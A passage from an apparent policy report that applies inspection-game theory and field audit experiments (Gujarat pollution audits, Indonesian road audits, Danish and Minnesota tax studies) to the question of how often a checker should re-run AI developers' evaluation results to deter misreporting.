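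Radar checks are cheap, so the Belgian police are limited by how many tickets they can process. This makes it more attractive to concentrate checks in an announced zone, because drivers there slow down and get few tickets. A checker with automated reruns but few people to investigate flagged results would be in a similar position. Concentrating reruns would save it less work than it saves the police, though, because honest developers' results would still trigger false alarms however well the reruns deterred misreporting.

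Having two groups also lets the police measure how much one more check deters crime, by dividing the difference in offending between the groups by the difference in checking. In the example with 100 citizens, a 51st check would lower the crime rate from 25% to 24.5%. A checker could compare its groups in the same way, but it would learn about misreports only from the results it re-runs, whereas a radar measures every car that passes. In the plan with 5% and 25% rates, the checker would have to estimate misreporting among the 750 lightly checked results from 37 or 38 reruns.

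### Several releases and one visible rerun

A developer that files all its results at once learns which ones the checker has chosen to rerun only when it's too late to change anything. If it files them over several releases, it can see how many reruns the checker has used before it files the next results.

Dresher's game from 1962 describes this situation. The inspector has *m* inspections for *n* periods, and the other side can count the visits. An inspection in the same period as a violation always catches it and ends the game. von Stengel solves a more general version, in which the violator may try several times. If a caught violator loses *b* times what a successful violation would have earned, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

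*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*),

where *n* and *m* are the periods and inspections that remain. The function *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of the terms C(*n*, *i*)*b*^(*m* − *i*) for every *i* from 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. With a single inspection left, *s*(*n*, 1) is just *b* + *n* and *s*(*n* − 1, 0) is 1, so *p* is 1/(*b* + *n*).

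In the running example, the penalty is nine times the gain. If the checker has one rerun for four releases and a rerun always catches a misreport, it re-runs the first release with probability 1/(9 + 4), or 1/13. The table shows what happens at later releases if the checker hasn't yet used the rerun.

| Release | Chance of a rerun now | Chance seen from the start | Developer's average profit from misreporting now |
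|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/13 | 1/13 | $2.3 million |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/13 | $1.7 million |
| 3 | 1/11 | 1/13 | $0.9 million |
| 4 | Certain | 10/13 | −$90 million |

The checker saves its rerun for the last of the four releases more than three times in four, because once the developer has seen the rerun happen, it can misreport freely on every remaining release. The chance of a rerun at each release is set so that the developer is indifferent between misreporting now and waiting, hoping the checker will use its rerun first. Either way, the developer expects to gain $2.3 million from one misreport over the four releases, so a single visible rerun doesn't deter it completely.

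Commitment solved the problem in a single round but only partly solves it here. If the checker commits to these probabilities, the developer is honest as long as the rerun is unused, but there is a 3/13 chance that the checker uses it before the last release, after which the developer misreports. Adding reruns quickly reduces the developer's expected gain, to about $240,000 with two reruns for the four releases and about $9,000 with three.

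The checker doesn't need to know whether it missed misreports in earlier releases. Von Stengel shows that the checker's best rerun probabilities are the same whether the developer intends one misreport or several, and whatever it gains from each, as long as the penalty is always the same multiple of the gain. A developer that misreports whenever it can would expect $4.6 million from the four releases instead of $2.3 million, but the checker's best strategy would still be to follow the table. If the penalty isn't proportional to the gain, the best rerun probability depends on how many more misreports the developer intends, which the checker can't observe. Proportional penalties avoid this problem and also make the threshold independent of the gain.

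### An independent draw for each release

Most of the problem comes from fixing the number of reruns in advance. Suppose the checker instead re-runs each release with a 10% chance, regardless of what happened at earlier releases. The developer then only breaks even on average by misreporting at any release, including one that follows a rerun. The checker needs an average of 0.4 reruns over the four releases, less than half as many as under the fixed plan, which deters less. Both figures assume that a rerun catches every misreport. If it catches 80%, the chance of a rerun at each release has to be 12.5%, and the average rises to 0.5 reruns.

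However, the checker can't know in advance how many reruns it will pay for. At a 10% rate, it will re-run none of the four releases in about 66% of cases, and two or more in about 5%. A checker with a budget for only one rerun would have to break its promise in that 5% of cases, and a developer that knew this would misreport once that rerun was done. Pooling many developers makes the total much more predictable. With 1,000 results a year and a 12.5% rate, the checker expects 125 reruns, and a reserve for another 20 is enough in about 97% of years.

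A contract between a developer and a checker should therefore promise a probability of a rerun for each result, rather than a fixed number of reruns, such as one a year. Companies may prefer a fixed number because it is easier to plan for. If they insist on one, the checker can still deter misreporting by hiding when it has used the rerun. If one hidden rerun is equally likely to fall on any of four releases, each has a 25% chance of being rerun, and the developer never learns that the remaining releases are safe from a rerun. But rerunning an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, so the checker could hide the rerun only if it had standing access to every model and its test setup. It would also have to keep any flag secret until the last release, and the developer could benefit from the false score until then.

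### Rates that depend on past conduct

An independent lottery treats a developer that the checker flagged last year like any other. In "Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted" (1988), Winston Harrington showed that an agency can do better by sorting companies into two groups by their records. It rarely inspects the group with good records and concentrates on the other. A company with a good record then has a reason to comply besides the fine, because a violation could move it into the group the agency inspects often.

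Suppose the law caps the penalty for a misreport at $20 million. With a gain of $10 million and a detection power of 80%, the threshold is 41.7%. Now suppose the checker also puts a flagged developer on probation and re-runs everything in its next six releases before they can go on sale. If this costs the developer $10 million per release in delays and staff time, probation adds $60 million to its loss from being flagged. The threshold for developers in good standing falls to 10 / (0.8 × (10 + 20 + 60)), or 13.9%. At that threshold, misreporting no longer pays, even though the expected fine is only $2.2 million, far less than the gain.

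*Regulatory Dealing* describes a similar puzzle in American environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, but firms still comply a significant part of the time. Harrington's two groups are one explanation. The paper proposes another, that the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. A checker might similarly overlook a small gap in a mathematics score if the developer gave it better access to the hacking tests. Such bargains would be hard to reconcile with a rerun rule that the checker announces in advance and applies to everyone.

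False alarms are a more serious problem for probation than for a simple fine. If reruns flag 5% of honest results, a developer that honestly reports 40 results a year and has 13.9% of them re-run has roughly a one-in-four chance of being put on probation within the year. It may then never get off, because with all 40 results re-run, the chance of at least one more false flag is 87%. A confirming rerun that cuts the false-alarm rate to 1.2% lowers this only to 38%. A better rule would let a developer leave probation if it has no more than four flags in the year. About 95% of honest developers would pass at the original false-alarm rate, and the checker could still fine each confirmed misreport.

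Probation also deters less when the developer has few releases left. If it plans only one more, the threat is worth $10 million instead of $60 million, and the threshold rises to 31.3%. A company about to be sold or to stop making frontier models therefore needs more reruns, even if its record is perfect.

A developer might also build a good record on results it has no reason to falsify, then take advantage of the lower rerun rate for the one result that matters. The checker can prevent this by letting the record lower the rerun rate only for tests with similar stakes. Years of honest mathematics scores are little evidence that a hacking score just below a trigger is honest.

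### Random dates and fixed dates

Some claims can still be checked long after a developer makes them. For example, a developer may state that the model on sale still refuses 95% of harmful requests, and later loosen a filter. The checker wants to detect the change soon after it happens, and has to choose when to check.

Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, study an inspector who can make one unannounced inspection during a fixed period, with a complete check at the end. The violator gains in proportion to the time between the violation and its discovery. A fixed inspection date fails because the violator can wait until it has passed. If the period were a calendar year and the inspector always came on 1 July, the violator could start on 2 July and remain undiscovered until the end of the year.

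For an error-free inspection, they reach the solution Diamond had already found. Over a calendar year, the inspector inspects once, on a random date between January and mid-August, with later dates more likely than earlier ones. Whatever the violator does, the violation lasts at most 4.4 months on average, whereas it could last six months if the inspection were known to fall in the middle of the year.

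If the inspection misses a fifth of violations and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the average rises to 5.4 months. Missed violations cause part of the increase, and false alarms add to it. The violator doesn't otherwise know when the inspector has been, but learns from a false alarm that the only inspection is over and that it's safe to start.

These inspectors can be relied on to carry out their random plan. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, model a regulator that can't be. A company's efforts affect whether it complies with a standard, but only after a delay, and the effects last. The company reports whether it complies. It pays a fine and isn't inspected while it admits a failure, but the regulator inspects it at regular, predictable intervals while it reports compliance. If the regulator misses an inspection, the company concludes that the regulator has stopped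 watching and stops making an effort. The regulator keeps inspecting to avoid this.

Random inspections would remove that discipline, since a company that doesn't know when to expect an inspection can't notice that the regulator has skipped one. Wagner and Knoepfle therefore find that a regulator without commitment can't gain by randomising. A regulator that can commit achieves the same compliance at a lower expected cost with random inspections. For reruns, this suggests that a checker with a public lottery should use it to pick random dates, and that one whose promises nobody can verify should publish a timetable and keep to it.

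Reruns can follow a predictable timetable without being easy to evade. A developer can't change a score it has already filed, so the checker could re-run a random eighth of the previous year's results every January, without revealing in advance which ones. The developer would have to keep each model version and its test setup for up to a year. It would also usually have benefited from a misreported score before the score was flagged, which raises the threshold in the running example from 12.5% to 13.9%. A fixed date is far less suitable for checking filters or safeguards on a model in use, because the developer can weaken them during the year and restore them just before the check.

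Reruns can also be worth doing for the information they give the public. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) considers a regulator that inspects a firm both to motivate it and to learn about its quality. According to Wagner and Knoepfle, Varas et al. find that random inspections motivate firms best, but that fixed dates may be better when the information has value for society, which is how they explain periodic safety checks on aircraft. A checker could combine fixed and random reruns by repeating the main safety tests on a set date each year, so that buyers have a recent figure, and drawing the remaining reruns by lottery.

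### One large inspection or several small ones

Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store with 100 sealed casks of spent fuel. Inspectors may visit at the end of each of the first three quarters, and at the end of the year they take a complete inventory, which reveals any missing fuel. Suppose they want to discover a broken seal within two quarters on average, even if the operator picks the best moment to break it. One, two or three visits can achieve this, provided the operator doesn't know in advance which quarters the inspectors will choose.

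| Visits before the inventory | Seals per visit | Seals in total | Checking time per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

The single large visit requires the fewest checks. It also saves on travel, so it is always the cheapest in a simple model with a fixed cost per visit and per seal. Avenhaus and Krieger add that this could change if checking 84 seals took more than a day and the inspectors had to stay overnight. They also note that a one-day visit may leave only two or three hours for checking seals. At three hours a day, the single visit takes three days in total, while the other two plans take four and six.

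A team has to obtain access and rebuild the developer's setup before it can repeat the first test. This favours re-running a batch of results together at one random date over re-running a few every quarter. But the reruns in a batch share any mistake in the setup, so a checker that got one setting wrong could wrongly flag many honestly reported results at once.

The high numbers in the table come from the goal of discovering a violation within two quarters, which takes no account of penalties. To model deterrence, Avenhaus and Krieger also consider what the operator gains and loses. If the operator gains a constant amount for each quarter a violation lasts and loses a fixed amount when inspectors discover it, the operator will stay honest if the gain per quarter multiplied by the average number of quarters to discovery is less than the loss.

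Suppose we replace the casks with 100 results, a false score earns a developer $10 million a month, and the penalty is $90 million. Without any reruns before the end of the year, a developer could misreport in January, earn $120 million and pay $90 million. To make this unprofitable, the checker has to discover the lie in less than nine months on average. By the same formulas, 34 error-free reruns at a single random date would be enough, as would 44 spread over two dates or 57 over three. If a false score earned $5 million a month, the developer would make $60 million in the year, which is less than the penalty, so the final check alone would deter it.

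All these figures depend on the complete inventory in December. Nobody re-runs all of a developer's evaluations at the end of the year, and a developer can keep profiting from a lie that survives the earlier reruns for as long as customers believe it. The IAEA doesn't set its schedule by such calculations. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the international community agrees on the frequency of visits and then provides the budget.

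## Do audited people and firms respond as the models predict?

Nobody appears to have measured how AI developers respond when their evaluations are re-run. The nearest evidence comes from governments that changed how they checked reports of pollution, public spending or income. They chose at random which people and firms the changes affected, so researchers could compare them with similar ones that weren't affected. The checks usually reduced false reporting, but by how much depended on what a check could prove and what happened afterwards.

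### Re-measured pollution in Gujarat

The closest parallel to reruns is an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which is often too low to cover the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these arrangements for half of 473 factories over two years.

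The researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings at the factories, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the technicians would repeat. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

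Near the end, the technicians also repeated some readings at factories under the old system. The auditors had reported airborne dust just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of these factories. The technicians found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. The table covers all pollutants and gives approximate figures derived from the paper's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
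|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to technicians | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors hid | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 7 |

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new auditing system reduced false reports of compliance by 81%. Some auditing firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character.

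The false readings also fit the earlier prediction about triggers, that someone who lies about a figure has to get it past the limit but gains nothing by moving it further. A checker could look for the same clustering just below the trigger in AI evaluations before re-running any of them. Suppose ten developers each report a hacking score, and an honest score has a 19% chance of falling just below the trigger. If all ten were honest, five or more scores would fall there less than 3% of the time. If each score had a 73% chance, as in Gujarat, five or more would fall there 97% of the time. The clustering wouldn't show which developers had lied, though, and some might have stopped improving a model's hacking skills just short of the trigger and reported the score honestly.

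The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from repeating the readings, because the changes were introduced together, but two weaker pieces of evidence help. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The bonus therefore seems to have had an effect of its own, though it relied on the repeat readings to measure accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at factories under the old system, presumably because they realised that technicians might turn up there too. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative. They also expect repeat readings to do little by themselves, because an auditor who has to win customers still profits from a reputation for leniency.

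The 81% is therefore more likely to be an upper limit on the effect of reruns than an estimate of it. A developer that tests its own model is both factory and auditor, so assigning auditors at random can't separate the two roles. That part of the reform applies better to the outside evaluators that developers now choose themselves.

The factories reacted as well, and average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. Only the dirtiest factories cut their emissions in response to the more accurate reports, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punishes violations. It threatens closure or cuts off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory exceeds the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution is over ten times the limit.

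### From a 4% audit risk to certainty

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a far larger change in the chance of an audit. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money, typically about $8,800 each. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but in randomly chosen districts, officials told the villages before construction began that an audit was certain. Olken's engineers later dug holes in the finished roads to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and used local prices and wages to estimate each road's actual cost.

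In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing. Raising the audit probability 25-fold, to certainty, cut this to 19.2%, a reduction of about 30%. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance.

The threshold formula may explain why the rest remained, since cheating is profitable even when an audit is certain if detection power and the penalty are low enough. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing paperwork or faulty tenders rather than proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main threat was that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken estimates that guaranteed audits would have cut the missing share to about 6% in villages where the head faced re-election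 within two years and so had more to lose.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audits themselves. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting to be audited. The auditors visited one village in each district early to show all the villages that the threat was real. A checker can make an announced audit rate credible in the same way.

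In villages expecting an audit, officials also gave more of the jobs to their own relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. A developer that expects its evaluations to be re-run might likewise turn to practices a rerun can't detect, such as leaving out tests on which its model did badly.

Olken also invited villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' participation greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was planned, but that the effect disappeared where one was. Official checks may therefore replace other people's vigilance instead of adding to it. For AI, the risk is that rivals and researchers test models less carefully once an official checker exists. In the earlier example, a fall in the chance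 of outside exposure from 15% to 2% was enough to make a $10 million misreport profitable.

### The same audit risk in three kinds of work

A checker with few specialists can't rerun every evaluation. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2011) studies more realistic audit probabilities in Brazil, where the federal audit agency chooses municipalities by public lottery and broadcasts the results on television. For one year, the agency raised the chance of an audit from about 5% to about 25% for 120 municipalities and informed their mayors by letter.

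The auditors looked at three areas of local government. The risk of being audited rose by the same amount in all three, in the same places and under the same auditors, but behavior changed in only one.

| Area | Likelihood of punishment | Effect of the higher audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Substantial: officials must document every step, and face fines and prison | Share of money involved in corruption down by about 10 percentage points |
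| Health services | Low: staff can dispute patients' complaints, and at worst lose their jobs | None found |
| Cash payments to poor families | High even without an audit: neighbours and local administrators can see a family's income and children | None found, and little cheating beforehand |

The explanations in the middle column are Zamboni and Litschig's interpretation, but they match the model well. In health services, detection power and the penalty were too low for more audits to matter. In the cash programme, other people already provided the deterrence. Zamboni and Litschig also cite Avis and colleagues, who found that mayors were more likely to be convicted the more corruption an audit revealed, while findings of mismanagement made no difference.

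Reruns could fall into either of the first two rows. If a developer has to keep its model version, test setup and transcripts, a false score leaves a paper trail, as a rigged purchase does. A dispute over whether the developer tried hard enough to bring out a model's hacking skills is more like one over how often a clinic was open. Extra reruns would probably do little to settle the dispute over the developer's effort.

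The Brazilian result comes from few audits, 30 in the municipalities with the higher audit risk and between 30 and 90 in the others. Zamboni and Litschig can't rule out that officials moved their corruption to money the federal agency doesn't audit, or waited until the audit risk fell again.

Other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that such effects can fade. When Buenos Aires began to monitor what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by about 15%, but nine months into the crackdown the reduction was about 10%. An Indian scheme that recorded whether nurses came to work improved attendance at first, but after 18 months it had no effect because its own administrators had undermined it. Duflo and colleagues have a similar worry about Gujarat, where the technicians might in time start colluding with the auditors.

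### Income that others report

The Danish tax authority ran the largest of these experiments, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010). The authority selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits showed that evasion depended almost entirely on whether a third party also reported the income. *Unwilling or unable to cheat* found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported to the tax authority, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so people evaded tax on only about 2% of income overall, and almost nine-tenths of that evasion came from the 5% that third parties didn't report.

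AI evaluations divide in a similar way. Anybody can test a released model on a public benchmark, while hacking tests on an unreleased model resemble income that only the taxpayer reports. Public benchmarks are a somewhat weaker check than employers' reports, because the tax authority receives an employer's figure automatically, whereas an outside laboratory may take months to repeat a benchmark, use a different setup, or not repeat it at all. Misreports of public scores should therefore be more common than 0.3%, but they may well still be rarer than misreports of private tests.

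It also means that a low overall rate of misreporting can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a developer files 40 results, 38 public ones that outsiders can test and two private ones that they can't. At the Danish rates, each public result would have a 0.3% chance of being false, and each private result a 37% chance. A checker that picked five of the 40 at random, with equal probability, would miss both private results 76% of the time. After many draws it would find few false reports and might conclude that nearly everything was in order. Re-running only the two private results would find far more false reports with fewer reruns.

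In the experiment, people whom the authority had audited reported more income the following year, presumably because the audit raised their estimate of the risk. The threatening letters also increased reported income, and the increase was larger when a letter stated a higher audit probability, which supports the idea that announced probabilities matter.

### When a warning backfires

An earlier experiment in Minnesota gave a less orderly result. In 1995 the state sent letters telling 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their upcoming returns. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) reported the state's results, and three economists from the project's advisory board later published their own analyses.

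Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* that people with low and middle incomes who received a letter paid more tax than the year before, relative to a control group that received no letter. The effect was much stronger among those whose type of income gave them more opportunity to evade, as the tax models predict.

High earners who received the letter, by contrast, reported much less income than high earners in the control group. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. They start low because they expect the auditor to challenge whatever figure they report and then settle somewhere in between.

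The basic rerun model leaves out negotiation, because its checker either flags a result or doesn't. In practice, a developer could dispute a flag by objecting to the checker's hardware, instructions to the model or scoring program. If it expected disputes to end in a compromise, it would have a reason to report a more extreme score. Suppose a developer's true hacking score is 56%, the trigger is 50%, and disputes usually end halfway between the reported score and the checker's. Reporting 49% would lead to a settlement of 52.5%, but reporting 42% would lead to 49%, just below the trigger. A checker can prevent this by fixing the test conditions and the flagging rule in advance and refusing to compromise on the score.

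### Laboratory inspection games

Field experiments seldom vary the penalty, so the best test of Tsebelis's claim that harsher penalties don't reduce violations comes from the laboratory. Heiko Rauhut's "Higher Punishment, Less Control?" (2009) reports an experiment in which some participants could steal and others could pay to inspect them. Heavier penalties made the inspectors check less often, as Tsebelis predicted. But they also reduced stealing, contrary to the equilibrium prediction that it would not change.

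A likely reason is that people react directly to the penalty they face and only partly anticipate how the other side will respond. The theory therefore seems to describe the inspectors better than the offenders. For AI evaluations, a heavier penalty may reduce misreporting even if the checker hasn't committed to a rerun rate, but the checker will probably do fewer reruns as a result.

The quality of audits matters as well as their frequency. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied the share of undeclared income that an audit found. Participants complied more after an effective audit but less after an ineffective one, so a poor audit was worse for later compliance than no audit. Participants who had been fairly honest before the audit reacted most strongly.

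The rerun formula can reproduce this if the developer is unsure how good the checker is. Suppose the developer thinks detection power is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, an average of 50%. With a gain of $10 million, a penalty of $90 million and no false alarms, the threshold rerun probability is 20%. If the developer then misreports a result and a rerun fails to notice, it should lower the chance that it faces the better checker to one in five. Its estimate of average detection power falls to 32%, and the threshold rises to 31%. If the rerun catches the misreport, the threshold falls to 15% instead. A checker that attempts more reruns than its staff can do properly may therefore teach developers that misreports go unnoticed.

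Mayors in Brazil also appear to learn from audits of other mayors. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* finds that past audits affect corruption in neighbouring municipalities that have local media, where mayors are most likely to hear the results. Published rerun results could similarly make other developers less or more likely to misreport.

### Why do people comply so much?

The basic tax model predicts that nearly everyone should evade, because audits are rare and penalties small, as the earlier American figures showed. The experiments help to distinguish between the usual explanations for why this doesn't happen.

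Third-party reports explain most of the puzzle in Denmark. Third parties report 95% of income, and that income is almost impossible to hide, so a model that counts only random audits greatly understates the chance of detection. Danes could have hidden the remaining 5% or so, but they hid only about 2% of their income. Third-party reports don't explain why they declared well over half of the income they might have hidden.

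The responses to letters and past audits show that beliefs about audit risk affect what people report, and that these beliefs are often vague enough for a single letter to change them. People may have overestimated the risk to begin with, but these responses don't show that they did. If anything, people who became more compliant after an audit must have thought the risk was lower before it than they did afterwards.

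Honesty is the remaining explanation, and the hardest to measure. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system had strong reasons to lie and almost nobody checking them, yet they reported about a third of the violations. Some may have been honest, while others may have worked for factories that didn't care what the report said because the regulator largely ignored it. The one-third figure is therefore closer to an upper bound on the effect of honesty there than to an estimate of it.

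Random assignment makes the groups in each experiment about equally honest on average, so the differences between them must come from the checks, the pay or the warnings. The experiments therefore support the models' predictions about the direction of change, even though the models predict the level of cheating badly. A checker can reasonably expect more reruns to reduce misreporting, but can't conclude from the formula that misreporting must be common wherever the rerun probability is below the threshold.

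### How AI developers differ from taxpayers

Most taxpayers can only guess their chance of an audit, but an AI company can employ lawyers, statisticians and former evaluators to estimate its own. It is less likely to overestimate the risk, so a vague threat that deters a small taxpayer may not deter the company. It is also more likely to notice when the checker reduces its reruns, which would make it more like the calculating player in Tsebelis's game than Rauhut's participants. The Minnesota taxpayers who most resemble such a company are the high earners, who responded to the warning by reporting less.

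Large developers should be more honest than the formula predicts, because it treats a company as a single decision-maker, and faking a score would require involving engineers. But relying on professional ethics would be risky, since the Gujarat auditors worked in teams of four qualified specialists and still hid most violations.

There are few leading developers, and an average effect in 473 factories or 40,000 taxpayers is weak evidence of what any one of them will do. A similar experiment on so few companies would also be almost useless. Suppose that three of six developers would misreport regardless of what the checker did, and the checker assigned three of the six at random to frequent reruns. There would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three misreporters ended up in the group with few reruns, and frequent reruns would then seem to have worked perfectly.

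A checker could avoid this problem by assigning frequent reruns to randomly chosen results instead of companies, since there are many more results. It would then have to deal with spillovers, where rerunning one result changes how a company reports others. Olken assigned audits to whole districts because he expected officials in one village to worry when auditors visited the next, and in Gujarat a repeat reading at one factory seems to have changed what auditors reported at others. News of a rerun would spread even faster within a single company. The comparison would then understate the effect of the reruns, because the company would report the control group's results more honestly too.

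AI developers also have no record of punishment like the one in Gujarat. In the year before the experiment there, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the factories, so everyone knew that a bad report could be expensive. If the first confirmed misreport leads only to a corrected score, AI developers may respond to further reruns much as Brazil's health workers responded to a higher audit risk.

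Finally, the Gujarat experiment lasted only two years and the Brazilian increase in audit risk only one, so the people being audited had little time to find ways around the checks. AI developers change their products every few months and have the technical skill to adapt. The laboratory and field results are therefore better evidence that a new rerun programme would reduce misreporting at first than that the reduction would last.
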